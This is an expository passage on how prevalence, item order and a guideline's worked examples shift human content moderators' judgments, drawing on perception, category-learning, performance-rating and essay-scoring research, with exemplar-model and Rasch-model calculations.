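The mix of posts in a rater's queue can change while the guideline stays the same. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when clear cases of a category become rare. In the simplest of their seven studies, 21 Harvard students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum throughout, and their judgments stayed the same. For the others, after the first 200 dots, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6%. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

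In the study closest to content moderation, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Other people had rated the proposals beforehand. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones. A study of threatening faces had a similar result.

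The shift still appeared when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when the drop was sudden. Instructions to judge the same dot the same way each time did not help. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students made the fitted effect about 30% smaller than with no instruction. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

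Range-frequency theory can explain the shift. A dot in the middle of the spectrum keeps a range value (R) of 0.5 as long as extreme dots still appear occasionally. But once 94% of dots come from the purple half, its frequency value (F) rises from 0.5 to 0.94. With a weight (w) of 0.5, its predicted judgment (J) rises from 0.5 to 0.72. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a follow-up by Levari (2022) that supports this explanation. Extending the range of the rare category, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, reduced or eliminated the effect. An extreme worked example might therefore help keep raters' judgments stable when their queue contains little serious harm, although it would be a poor guide to where the boundary lies.

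Other researchers have moved colour categories by changing the context. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* reports that the range of recently seen colours can shift the border between two categories. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes two replications of the shift in "blue". It also found that the mix of colours changed how similar the colours seemed to people who were not categorising them. This is some evidence that context can change the impression itself, not only how people use a label.

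Rarity can also move the threshold the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online, with 51 people in the analysis, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more borderline dots blue, as before. When they learned after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. Sensitivity hardly changed in either condition, so the threshold must have moved. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are answering "blue" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice how many of their mistakes are false alarms.

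Their second experiment is more like working from a guideline. Before starting, 48 people read definitions of two kinds of shape, bumpy "Kikis" and rounded "Boubas", and saw clear examples of both. When Boubas became rare, people who received feedback accepted fewer borderline shapes as Boubas. People without feedback accepted more, unless they had already done the task with feedback, in which case they kept the stricter threshold they had just learned. Definitions and clear examples were evidently not enough to keep the threshold fixed. Borderline examples might have worked better, but the experiment did not include any.

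Albrecht and Spektor note that the widening seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which is hard to explain from the mix of items alone. They trained a small neural network on correct labels, and it shifted the other way, recognising only 61% of the items in the rare category. This fits the results with feedback, since training on correct labels is a form of feedback.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 effects from 29 publications on visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The researchers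 also describe recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which rarity without feedback did not make people more willing to report a target.

Searching a crowded image differs from judging one post, and moderators probably get more feedback than Levari's students but less than people who are told the right answer every time. Still, a company that trains raters on a batch that is half harmful and then gives them a queue that is nearly all benign has reproduced the drop in prevalence in these experiments. The raters' threshold may move, and the company can't know in which direction without checking.

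### The influence of the previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for the influence of the previous item in datasets that crowd workers had already labelled. They modelled each answer as

current answer = β₀ + β₁ × previous answer + β₂ × correct answer + noise

and used a logistic version for tasks with two possible answers. If the previous answer has no influence, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means that answers move towards the previous one, and a negative β₁ that they move away from it.

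In two tasks with binary answers, β₁ was negative after the researchers excluded workers who gave the same answer throughout. It was −0.19 when workers judged whether one text followed from another, and −0.51 when they judged which of two events came first. A β₁ of −0.51 means that the odds of a worker giving an answer were about 40% lower if their previous answer was the same than if it was the opposite. Contrast may explain this, but so may the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect answers to alternate. A moderator who has just removed four posts in a row might expect the next one to be acceptable, whatever it contains.

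Scores for machine translations on a 100-point scale moved towards the previous score. The coefficient on the previous score (β₁) was 0.03 for good workers and 0.19 for workers who failed the quality checks. Among the good workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they had settled on a way of using the scale. Ratings of emotion in news headlines showed no significant effect among the more accurate workers.

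Even a β₁ as small as 0.03 does not average out if every worker sees the items in the same order. A translation that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than one that followed a poor one, and averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a separate random order for each worker, so that the errors cancel. The examples in a guideline are usually the same for every rater, so any bias they cause is shared, and hiring more raters won't remove it.

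### What favours assimilation or contrast

The effect of a worked example probably depends on how similar it is to the post being rated. Jones, Love and Maddox distinguished the effects of recent items on perception from their effects on decisions, and found both in experiments on category learning. Perception of an item shifted away from the previous item. But feedback about the previous item's category pulled the next response towards that category if the two items were similar, and away from it if they were not. A worked example comes with its correct label, much like an item with feedback, so a boundary example should pull judgments of similar posts towards its own side of the line. Exemplar models describe this process in more detail (see "How people learn a category's boundary from rules and examples").

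Extreme examples seem more likely to produce contrast. In an experiment by Herr (1986), people judged an ambiguous stranger to be more hostile after encountering the names of moderately hostile figures, but less hostile after encountering the names of extremely hostile ones. Judging hostility is similar to judging harmful content, but this is weak evidence because many experiments of this type, known as social priming, have failed to replicate. Pepitone and DiNubile (1976) reported contrast in judgments of how severe crimes are.

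The answer format may also matter, because a numerical scale gives raters a value to start from. Mathur and colleagues found that ratings on a 100-point scale moved toward the previous answer, while responses in binary tasks moved away from it. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scale.

### A message on which the accounts disagree

Suppose someone on the forum tells a 78-year-old in a thread about driving, "Hand over the keys, grandad, before you kill somebody." The guideline's only example is the post about parasites, which is marked harmful with a severity of 9 out of 10. Raters score the new message's severity and decide whether to remove it.

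If insufficient adjustment is right, raters start near 9 and give the message a higher score than they would have without the example. Selective accessibility also predicts a higher score, provided raters notice that both posts treat older people as a cost or danger to everyone else. An equally severe example that mocked older people's looks should then have less effect. With scale distortion, raters give the message a higher score without seeing it as more severe, so they would still rank it in the same place among other messages and might be no more likely to remove it. Range-frequency theory predicts that the example stretches the range and makes the message look milder, so fewer raters remove it.

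Contrast seems more likely than anchoring to have the stronger effect on the decision to remove here, because the example is extreme and the 9 has less influence on a yes-or-no answer than on a numerical rating. The invented figures for the email joke also assumed contrast, with fewer flags after the post about parasites than after the milder one about voting. If anchoring were stronger, the joke would get more flags after the post about parasites.

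## How people learn a category's boundary from rules and examples

A rater who reads "Hand over the keys, grandad, before you kill somebody" has to decide whether it demeans people because of their age. Range and contrast effects may change how severe the message looks to her, but she also needs some idea of where the category ends. Psychologists disagree about whether people store a category as a rule, a summary of the typical case or a collection of individual cases. A worked example would affect each of these differently. The evidence comes from studies of how people learn from cartoon animals, geometric shapes, algebra and poetry, so applying it to harmful content is an inference.

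### Rules, prototypes and exemplars

On a rule-based account, people check whether an item has the features the rule names and ignore everything else. The rater would ask whether the message demeans someone and whether it does so because of age. The rater would not consider that one of the guideline's examples is also about driving.

On a prototype account, people form a summary of the typical member of a category and compare new items with it. A rater might have a general impression of ageist posts, perhaps a contemptuous remark about old people being useless, and judge how closely a new message matches it. Smith and Minda argue for this account of category learning.

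Exemplar accounts don't rely on a summary of the category. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people judge a new item entirely from stored examples, and that the item acts as a cue for retrieving similar ones. The message about car keys might remind the rater of the post claiming that nobody over 70 is fit to vote. If the guideline marked that post as harmful, she would lean towards removing the message, even if she had no general idea of what ageism is.

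*Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) distinguishes rules from similarity by how people match an item with what they know. An item either meets a rule's condition or doesn't, regardless of most of its details, while its similarity to a remembered case varies by degree and depends on those details. The same knowledge can be used either way. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to a particular monkey, or use it to guess that gorillas like them too. A rater can likewise treat the voting post as a rule against one specific claim, or as a case to compare with jokes about email.

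### Calculating the line from examples

Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, published in 1986, expresses the exemplar account as a formula. According to *The generalized context model* (2012), a chapter in a book edited by Pothos and Wills, people store individual examples in memory and classify an object by its similarity to them. If posts differ only in severity, the similarity between a post at severity x and an example at severity e is

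s(x, e) = exp(−c|x − e|)

where c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the basic version of the model, the chance that a rater calls the post harmful is its summed similarity to the harmful examples, divided by its summed similarity to all the examples. The line is where this chance is 50%. The calculations below set c to 1.

Suppose a guideline has an allowed example at severity 2 and a harmful one at 8. A post at 5 is three points from each, so it is equally similar to both, and the boundary between allowed and harmful is at 5.

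The writer then adds an allowed example at 6. Between 6 and 8, the two sums are equal when

exp(−(x − 2)) + exp(−(x − 6)) = exp(−(8 − x))

which gives x = ½[8 + ln(e² + e⁶)], or about 7.0. The line is almost exactly midway between 6 and 8, because the example at 2 is now too far away to matter much.

If she also adds a harmful example at 7, the line moves back down to ½[ln(e² + e⁶) − ln(e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁸)], or about 6.35. This is slightly below the midpoint of the two added examples because the harmful example at 8 is close enough to add some weight, while the allowed one at 2 is too far away. Although every example is labeled correctly, the chance that a post at 6.5 is labeled harmful is 95% with the original two examples, 27% after the allowed one at 6 is added, and 57% with all four.

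The line falls in different places under the other accounts. In the table, the prototype line is midway between the average allowed example and the average harmful one. The rule line is midway between the two closest examples with opposite labels, on the assumption that raters infer a simple cut-off and place it there.

| Severity of the examples | Exemplar | Prototype | Cut-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
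| Allowed 2; harmful 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Allowed 2, 6; harmful 8 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Allowed 2, 6; harmful 7, 8 | 6.35 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| Allowed 2, 6, 6; harmful 7, 8 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

With four examples, the prototype line falls below 6, so a rater who averaged each side's examples would get one of the guideline's own examples wrong. The last row adds a second allowed example at 6. A cut-off rule doesn't move, but the exemplar line does, because each example adds to its side's total. If raters work this way, a guideline with many allowed examples and few harmful ones makes them more lenient, even when the examples closest to the line stay the same.

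These are all changes in the threshold. In every exemplar case above, each extra point of severity near the threshold raises the odds of a harmful label about sevenfold, so the boundary pair moves the threshold without making raters more sensitive to differences in severity, which depends on c. Comparing two very similar posts might raise c by teaching raters to notice finer differences, but the model has no mechanism for this.

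The model also does not represent severity as ordered. With a single harmful example at 8, a post at 10 is no more likely to get a harmful label than a post at 8, although any rater would know it is worse. Hahn and Chater cite experiments in which people extended a learned relation beyond the range they had practised on, and regard this as strong evidence against accounts based only on similarity.

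The accounts are hard to tell apart by experiment. Nosofsky and Johansen show that a single exemplar model can reproduce many results that other researchers had attributed to rules or prototypes, if attention to different features can change. That counts in the model's favour but also makes it harder to refute. Hahn and Chater point out that almost everything a similarity account predicts depends on which items people find similar. A guideline's writer can't assume that raters see the same similarities she does.

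### When a rule already settles the case

The calculation leaves out the written rule. Allen and Brooks (1991) tested whether examples still affect people who have a rule that settles every case. *On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice* (Noelle, 2001) describes their first experiment, in which people sorted cartoon animals into "builders" and "diggers". A typical rule was that a builder has at least two of three features: an angular body, spots and long legs. The animals also differed in neck length, number of legs and background scenery, none of which affected the category.

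People practised on eight animals, seeing each one five times and learning the right answer after every attempt. They then classified those eight again, mixed with eight new ones, without feedback. Each new animal differed from one of the practice animals only in whether it had spots. For half of the new animals, this difference changed the category, so an animal that was a digger under the rule looked almost the same as a builder they had practised on. People classified about 55% of these correctly, compared with about 80% of the other new animals. Correct answers also took longer when the category had changed.

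In hate-speech labelling, the equivalent would be a post that repeats most of a worked example but leaves out the slur that made the example hate speech. A rater may know that the slur is what counts and still remove the post because it reminds her of the example.

Allen reports further experiments in the doctoral thesis *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*. When people concentrated on accuracy, they took much longer but still did worse on the animals that resembled one from the other category. Fewer than half thought of similarity when asked what had caused their errors, so asking raters whether an example influenced them is probably a poor test. But people usually noticed their mistakes at once, which suggests that they hadn't forgotten the rule and were using it as a check.

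### How similar does the example have to be?

Later experiments suggest the effect is more limited. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, found two flaws in the original design. Animals with all three features of their category were easy to classify, and their near-twins were always in the same category. The misleading animals also took more work to classify, because someone checking the features in the order of the rule always needed all three for them but only two for the others.

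Thibaut and Gelaes changed the order of the features and compared only animals that required three checks. They used drawings from a later experiment by Regehr and Brooks and kept the rule in view on a sheet of paper. The 24 students made errors on 10% of the misleading animals and 6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, the near-twins differed in body shape instead of spots. A separate group had picked the animal with the changed body as the closer match to the original 76% of the time. The 20 students in this experiment made errors on 45% of the misleading animals and 3% of the others. So the effect can be very large, but it seems to require close resemblance. A worked example is therefore most likely to mislead raters about near-copies of itself, such as a meme with a new caption or a slogan with one word changed, which moderators probably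 see often.

Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos raised a different objection, that a rule requiring any two of three features is equivalent to a prototype with a threshold and so may encourage people to think in terms of similarity. In *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application* (2002), they gave 91 students stricter rules about geometric figures. One group's rule required a single feature, and the other's required three. Twelve figures illustrated the rule, and the test figures varied in how closely they resembled these twelve in ways irrelevant to the rule.

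With the one-feature rule, resemblance to an illustration did not reliably affect how accurately or quickly students accepted figures that met the rule. With the three-feature rule, they wrongly rejected 4.6% of the valid figures that closely resembled an illustration and 6.1% of those that were less similar. They were also slower on the less similar figures, by 110 milliseconds in the first block of trials and 37 milliseconds in the last.

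These small effects suggest that a simple rule with clear conditions protects well against the influence of examples. But many content rules are closer to the one Allen and Brooks used than to a one-feature test, because raters have to weigh several signs, any of which may be enough. The objection therefore weakens the experiment more as evidence about rules in general than as evidence about moderation.

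### Can people ignore the examples?

*Exemplar similarity and rule application* (Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues, 2010) reports four more experiments in which irrelevant similarities again affected errors and response times, even though attending to them made performance worse. The researchers conclude that people can't consciously control the effect. In *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, Brumby and Hahn (2017) tried to reproduce the results with a computer model that could either apply the rule or retrieve stored examples. With feedback, the model learned to favor the more reliable rule, and the effect of similarity shrank. People given feedback still showed the effect, although they made few errors overall.

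In Allen's thesis, by contrast, people could set similarity aside when the rule conflicted with their earlier experience on nearly every item. They may need conflict that frequent to notice that the examples are misleading them. A rater whose examples mislead her on one post in fifty might therefore not notice.

The findings also may not apply to text. Allen found no effect when the animals appeared as written lists of features. Thibaut and Gelaes suggest that this was because such lists all look much alike, and they found an effect with drawings cut into separate parts. A cruel post about someone's dead mother is much easier to remember than "round body, spots, short legs", so posts may work more like the drawings than the lists, but no one has tested this.

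Relying on examples can be rational because, as Noelle points out, teachers' rules are often approximate and have exceptions, while things that look alike usually belong to the same category. But when he simulated an optimal memory on the builders and diggers task, it followed the rule perfectly. It made the same errors as people only after he added a mechanism for rehearsing the examples. If he is right, repeatedly rereading a guideline's examples would increase their influence on raters' judgments.

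### When the example contradicts the instructions

Allen and Brooks's examples all agreed with the rule, but LeFevre and Dixon (1986) gave people written instructions for solving inductive reasoning problems together with an example that followed a different procedure. People could not follow both, so their answers showed which they had used. Across six experiments, most participants consistently followed the example.

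This may be partly because an example is easier to follow than a written procedure, which needs interpretation. A reader who is unsure what the procedure means can use the example to work it out. She may then never notice that the two conflict, and even if she does, she can't know which one is the mistake.

LeFevre and Dixon's experiments were about how to solve a problem rather than where a category ends, and their participants knew less about the purpose of their instructions than raters who have discussed a policy with a trainer know about the policy's purpose. Still, the result suggests that a company can't count on a written rule to correct a mislabelled example, such as the one in Meta's leaked training material that marked a slur against a transgender teenager as allowed.

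Raters' reliance on the guideline's examples may change with experience, but psychologists have disagreed about whether it grows or shrinks. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe one theory in which learners start with examples and move to abstract rules, and another in which they start with rules and come to rely on examples. Their own account combines both in overlapping stages. Allen concluded that similarity to earlier cases may become more important with practice.

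In an exemplar model, the earlier cases that a rater compares new posts with soon include thousands from her own queue. These would outweigh the guideline's six examples, but she judged the earliest of them with the six examples fresh in her mind. Unless someone corrects her, the examples could still influence her judgments through her past decisions after she has forgotten the examples themselves.

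### Why teachers use worked examples

Examples are still worth including because beginners learn a great deal from them. Sweller and Cooper (1985) had algebra students either study worked solutions alongside some of their practice problems or solve all the problems themselves. Those who studied solutions finished the practice faster, then solved similar problems more quickly and with fewer errors. The usual explanation for this worked-example effect is that beginners who have to search for a solution have little attention left for learning the method.

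In Sweller and Cooper's experiments, worked examples helped only with problems that had the same structure as the examples. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) found that worked examples helped inexperienced trade apprentices, but that apprentices learned more from solving problems as they gained experience. Someone who already knows a method gains little from reading it again. New raters may therefore need many basic examples, while experienced ones would learn more from labelling difficult posts and comparing their answers with the policy team's.

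A worked solution in algebra shows every step, but many guideline examples show only the post and its label. A reason beside the label corresponds to those steps, so research on worked examples supports examples with reasons better than it supports examples without them.

Guidelines teach a category rather than a method, and researchers have studied category learning separately. *Learning From Examples*, a review of worked-example research, describes typical studies in which students saw many members and non-members of a category and were then asked to identify new members. Researchers ran these studies to find out how teachers should choose, present and order examples.

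Robert Tennyson and colleagues did some of the best-known work of this kind. In 1972, Tennyson, Woolley and Merrill taught students to recognise trochaic metre, in which a stressed syllable comes before an unstressed one. They paired examples with non-examples that were as similar as possible in everything except the metre. They also varied the examples widely in irrelevant features and included both easy and hard ones. They measured an example's difficulty by how many people classified it correctly when given only the definition.

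Tennyson and colleagues also deliberately chose some poor sets of examples, and could predict the mistakes students would make. Students drew the category too narrowly when they saw only easy examples, and too widely when they saw hard examples without matched non-examples. When the examples shared an irrelevant feature, students thought that feature was part of the definition.

### The same errors in a harassment guideline

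Suppose the forum also has a rule against harassment: "Remove posts that abuse another user in order to humiliate or frighten them." The writer chooses threats of violence as her only harmful examples, because nobody will dispute them. A man comments under every photograph a woman posts, "Still alone, I see. Same time tomorrow?" The rule covers this, but raters have drawn the category too narrowly and leave the comments up because they look nothing like threats. The writer could add a harmful example that contains no threat.

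She might instead worry that raters will miss subtle abuse, and show them only subtle examples marked as harmful, such as the reply to a speaker, "Lovely talk. Who wrote it for you?" Without examples of allowed comments, raters make the category too wide and start removing ordinary criticism such as "The talk was thin and half the figures were out of date." A matched non-example would be "Lovely talk. Who did the slides for you?", marked as allowed. It has almost the same wording and tone but doesn't suggest that the speaker is incapable.

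Raters who base the category on an irrelevant feature can make both kinds of mistake at once. Suppose the harmful example has a severity of 8 and contains swearing, while the allowed one has a severity of 2 and doesn't. Swearing is irrelevant to the rule, but raters notice it. The generalized context model can represent this by weighting each feature when calculating the distance between posts. In this example, a difference in swearing adds as much distance as three points of severity.

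A friendly post at severity 4 that contains swearing is then four points from the harmful example and five from the allowed one. It has a 73% chance of being labeled harmful, compared with 12% if raters ignored the swearing. For a politely worded but cruel post at severity 6, the chance falls from 88% to 27%, so raters would usually remove the friendly post and leave up the cruel one.

The writer can correct this without mentioning swearing in the rule by adding an allowed post at severity 3 that contains swearing and a harmful post at severity 7 that doesn't. Even if raters give swearing as much weight as before, the chance of a harmful label is now 5% for the friendly post and 95% for the cruel one. The new examples might also teach raters to pay less attention to swearing, which would help them judge posts that are less similar to the examples.

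Crowd-work researchers have tested boundary examples with annotators directly (see "Experiments with examples in annotation instructions").

### Is there a correct answer to teach?

The teaching research may seem to have little to offer guideline writers. A teacher knows whether a line of verse is trochaic, but there is often no agreed answer on whether a sarcastic remark is harassment, and a category can be "too wide" only if it has a correct boundary.

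But builders and diggers had no natural boundary either. An animal with spots and long legs was a builder because the experimenters said so, and people could still learn the category or get it wrong. The three errors are equally well defined wherever a policy's author has a definite answer for raters to apply.

A more serious difference is that raters can't check whether a post humiliates someone the way people in Allen and Brooks's experiment could check whether an animal had spots. People in the experiment didn't need the examples, so it was a mistake to follow them against the rule. A rater with a vague rule does need examples, and a similar one may be her best evidence of what the rule's author meant. Similar examples may well influence her even more than they influenced people sorting animals, but that wouldn't necessarily lead to more errors.

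Matched pairs also require the guideline writer to know which features are irrelevant. A poem's subject clearly has no bearing on its metre, but people disagree about whether it matters that an insult is aimed at a politician, or that the person who wrote it was provoked. A guideline writer who shows the same insult aimed at a politician and at a private user, and marks both as harmful, takes a side in that disagreement and teaches raters that the difference in target doesn't matter.

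## Evidence from performance ratings and essay scoring

Like moderation teams, employers and examination boards write down a standard, choose a few examples of it, and ask many people to apply it to cases that the examples don't cover. Some print the examples on the rating form, next to the scores they illustrate. Researchers have studied such examples for decades, and in a few experiments they changed only the examples in the instructions. The raters in this research judged lecturers, managers, trainee pilots and school essays, not harmful content.

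### How a behaviourally anchored scale is built

An ordinary form might ask a supervisor to score an employee's cooperativeness from 1 to 7 and leave her to decide what a 5 looks like. A behaviourally anchored rating scale attaches a description of concrete behaviour, a behavioural anchor, to points on the scale. Smith and Kendall proposed the method in 1963. Carretta and Walters (1991), in *The Development of Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales (BARS)*, set out its steps:

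1. A group of people who know the job name the dimensions of performance and define each one.
2. A second group writes examples of good, average and poor behaviour for each dimension.
3. A third group gets the examples in random order and sorts them back into dimensions, a step known as retranslation.
4. A fourth group rates how good or bad the behaviour in each example is.
5. A researcher picks examples that cover the whole scale and whose ratings varied little.

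Carretta and Walters used a version of this method to build rating scales for student pilots in the US Air Force. Fighter pilots first helped to identify eight traits. Twenty flying instructors then wrote 261 examples, which a psychologist and two other experts cut to 73 by merging similar ones and dropping unclear ones. Another 22 instructors sorted the 73 by trait. At least 15 of them agreed on the trait for only 37 examples, and for 11 of those they chose a different trait from the one the example was written for. "Student is constantly unprepared for sorties" was written for the aggressiveness scale, but 21 of the 22 put it under achievement motivation. The instructors mixed up four of the traits, including decisiveness and leadership, so often that the researchers built no scales for those four.

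The sorting step would also suit a content guideline. If the forum's raters can't agree whether "Hand over the keys, grandad" belongs under the rule on age or the rule on harassment, using it as an example of either rule will probably confuse them.

However, selecting examples for agreement can leave a gap in the middle of the scale. Eight examples remained for achievement motivation, which was rated from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Five had average ratings between 3.24 and 3.71, the other three had averages between 1.10 and 1.23, and none described a middling student. This is partly because the instructors had mostly supplied examples of plainly good or bad conduct. But any procedure that discards the examples people disagree about will tend to discard boundary examples, leaving raters with clear cases that give little guidance on where the line falls.

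Smith and Kendall also recommended that an anchor describe what the person "could be expected to" do, as in "The student could be expected to make excuses for his/her performance." Instructors may never have seen a particular student make excuses, so this wording has them predict the student's behavior from everything they have seen.

### What the anchors were meant to cure

The anchors were supposed to give each point on the scale the same meaning for every rater. Researchers hoped this would reduce leniency (giving nearly everyone high scores) and halo (letting one strength or weakness affect all of a person's other scores).

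The improvement from behavioural anchors was modest. Borman and Dunnette (1975), in *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, had 23 US Navy officers rate their subordinates on three kinds of scale: one with behavioural anchors, one with the same dimensions and definitions but no anchors, and one listing personality traits. The anchored scales did somewhat better on three of four measures, but the choice of scale never explained more than 5% of the variation in any of them. In 1980 Landy and Farr reviewed many such comparisons, found that no format was clearly best, and called for a moratorium on the subject. Researchers largely respected it for the next 30 years, according to Cambon and Steiner (2015), in *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating Processes*.

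Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, think that earlier researchers gave up too soon, because they had measured leniency and halo instead of accuracy. Employees may have earned the high scores that look like leniency. Later research found that leniency and halo were only weakly related to accuracy, and that raters who showed more of them were sometimes more accurate. A change in average scores, like a change in flag rates, doesn't show whether raters have become better or worse. The disappointing comparisons therefore don't show whether anchors help raters judge correctly. They also don't show whether the choice of anchor matters, because they tested scales with anchors against scales without them.

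### Anchors that were true but unrepresentative

Murphy and Constans (1987), in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, directly tested how the choice of anchor affects ratings. They had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate them on scales anchored with examples of either good or bad performance. Each example described something that happened on the tape but was not typical of the lecturer.

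Suppose a lecturer explains her subject well for most of an hour, but loses her place in her notes once and gives one witty answer to a question. One rater's form lists "loses place in notes" near the bottom of the scale. Another rater's form has no such entry, but lists a witty answer to a question near the top. Each entry accurately describes something she did but is not a fair summary of the hour. In the experiment, ratings moved towards the anchors, an effect called assimilation (for explanations, see "Anchoring and comparison effects in judgments of severity").

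Half the participants read the scales before the lectures and half only afterwards. If the anchors worked by directing people's attention during the lectures, those who read them first should have shown more bias. The two groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers concluded that anchors may distort what raters recall but probably don't affect what they observe.

That conclusion should be treated with some caution because it rests on the absence of a significant difference. If the 180 people formed four equal groups, an average anchor effect of about 0.3 standard deviations would have been significant, but the difference between the effects on early and late readers would have had to be about 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment might well have missed a considerably larger effect on early readers than on late ones.

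The result may also have had little to do with memory. Both groups had the anchors in front of them when they chose a score. A rater may remember the whole lecture well but still look down the form for a description that fits, see that the lecturer did lose her place, and mark that point on the scale. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters treated anchors as specific things to look for, although each anchor was meant as only one example among many. Smith and Kendall's wording might not prevent this, because a rater who has just watched a lecturer lose her place has good reason to think that she "could be expected to" do so.

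If unrepresentative anchors distort memory, they should matter little in content moderation when the rater can reread the post. But if raters search for a match between the post and an anchor, having the post on the screen won't help and may even make a misleading match easier to find.

*Behaviorally Anchored Bias* (Piotrowski, Barnes-Farrell and Esrig, 1989) repeated and extended the experiment. Cambon and Steiner cite both papers among those suggesting that a scale's design can influence what raters notice as well as what they remember, so not all researchers consider it settled whether scales affect observation.

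### Bias on one scale and not on the others

An unrepresentative anchor would do more damage if it affected a rater's whole view of the lecturer. *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1989) reports two studies in which researchers altered the anchors on one of the scales from the original experiment and looked at ratings on other dimensions, some close in meaning to the altered one and some not. Neither study found that the bias spread. The researchers concluded that such bias would not have a substantial effect on performance ratings in organisations.

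That is reasonable for an employer who averages many scores. If a badly chosen anchor lowers one of eight scores by a full point, the employee's average falls by only an eighth of a point. In moderation, a post that breaks one rule usually comes down even if it complies with all the others, so bias confined to one category can still decide what happens to the post.

The finding is also mildly reassuring. If it applies to judgments of content, poor examples under the forum's rule on age should have little effect on judgments under its harassment rule, and the writer would know to look for errors in judgments under the age rule.

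### Anchor papers

Essay scoring resembles content moderation more closely than performance appraisal does, because scorers can keep the text in front of them while they judge it. Many large examinations use a rubric, which describes what each score means, and anchor papers, which are real student essays that show what each score looks like. According to *Training Packets* (2008), a guide from the US National Center for Education Statistics, the trainer reads out the question and the description of each score level, then takes the scorers through the anchor papers before they score anything. Practice sets follow.

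Osborn Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2009), in *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment*, examined how changing the anchor papers affects scoring when the rubric stays the same. Raters scored a set of student writing using anchor papers from either a single school grade or three grades. The two sets of anchor papers produced different scores and different rankings of the students' work.

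This comparison comes close to an example-swap experiment, with one written standard and two sets of examples that both fit it, though it is less clear whether the two sets were equally valid. A rubric might reserve its top score for "a fully developed argument". If every anchor paper comes from ten-year-olds, scorers learn what a fully developed argument looks like at the age of ten. If the top paper comes from a thirteen-year-old, they learn a more demanding standard, and a ten-year-old who would have earned full marks under the first set may not under the second. An examiner could defend either standard. The anchor papers may have settled whether students are compared with their own age group or with everyone, which the rubric left open.

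The choice also affects what the scores mean over time. If each grade has its own set of anchor papers, a student who improves at the same pace as her classmates could get the same score every year, whereas her score should rise if several grades share one set.

A company that moderates many communities has a similar choice, even if the text of its rule against abuse is the same for all of them. It can give raters examples from each community, so that they learn what counts as abuse among teenage gamers or in a support group for the bereaved. Or it can use the same examples everywhere, but then raters may mistake one community's ordinary banter for abuse because the examples came from a more polite community.

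### Can a model separate strict examples from strict raters?

Two groups of scorers may differ because of their anchor papers, or because one group happens to contain stricter people. Osborn Popp and colleagues analysed their ratings with many-facet Rasch models, which estimate several influences on a score together. The basic Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, relates a person's ability to the difficulty of a question. Linacre extended it in 1989 to include the rater. In a common version,

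ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

Pₖ is the chance that an essay gets score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance that it gets the score just below. B is the writer's ability, D is the task's difficulty, C is the rater's severity, and Fₖ is the difficulty of moving up from score k − 1 to score k. The facets are the writers, tasks and raters. All the terms are on the same log-odds scale, so they can be added or subtracted.

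Suppose B is 1, D and C are 0, and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.5. The log-odds are 0.5, so among the ratings of 3 or 4, about 62% will be 4s. If the rater is stricter by one unit, the log-odds fall to −0.5 and the share of 4s falls to 38%. (The same model can describe decisions to flag a post, but "severity" would then measure reluctance to flag, so a high value of C would describe a lenient rater.)

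A researcher can treat the anchor papers as a further facet by subtracting another term, A, for the strictness of each set:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − A − Fₖ

But if each rater uses only one set of anchor papers, the ratings depend on rater strictness (C) and anchor-paper strictness (A) only through their sum, C + A. If we raise A by one unit for one set and lower C by one unit for every rater who used it, all the predicted scores stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the raters or the anchor papers were strict.

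To separate the two, the researcher needs information from outside the formula. She could randomly assign many raters to the two sets, which makes the groups' average severity about equal. She could first have both groups score some of the same essays with the same anchor papers. Or each rater could use both sets, though the first might still influence how they score with the second. Osborn Popp and colleagues presume that the anchor papers caused the difference and that the two groups did not differ in overall severity. This is more credible if the groups were comparable before they saw the papers.

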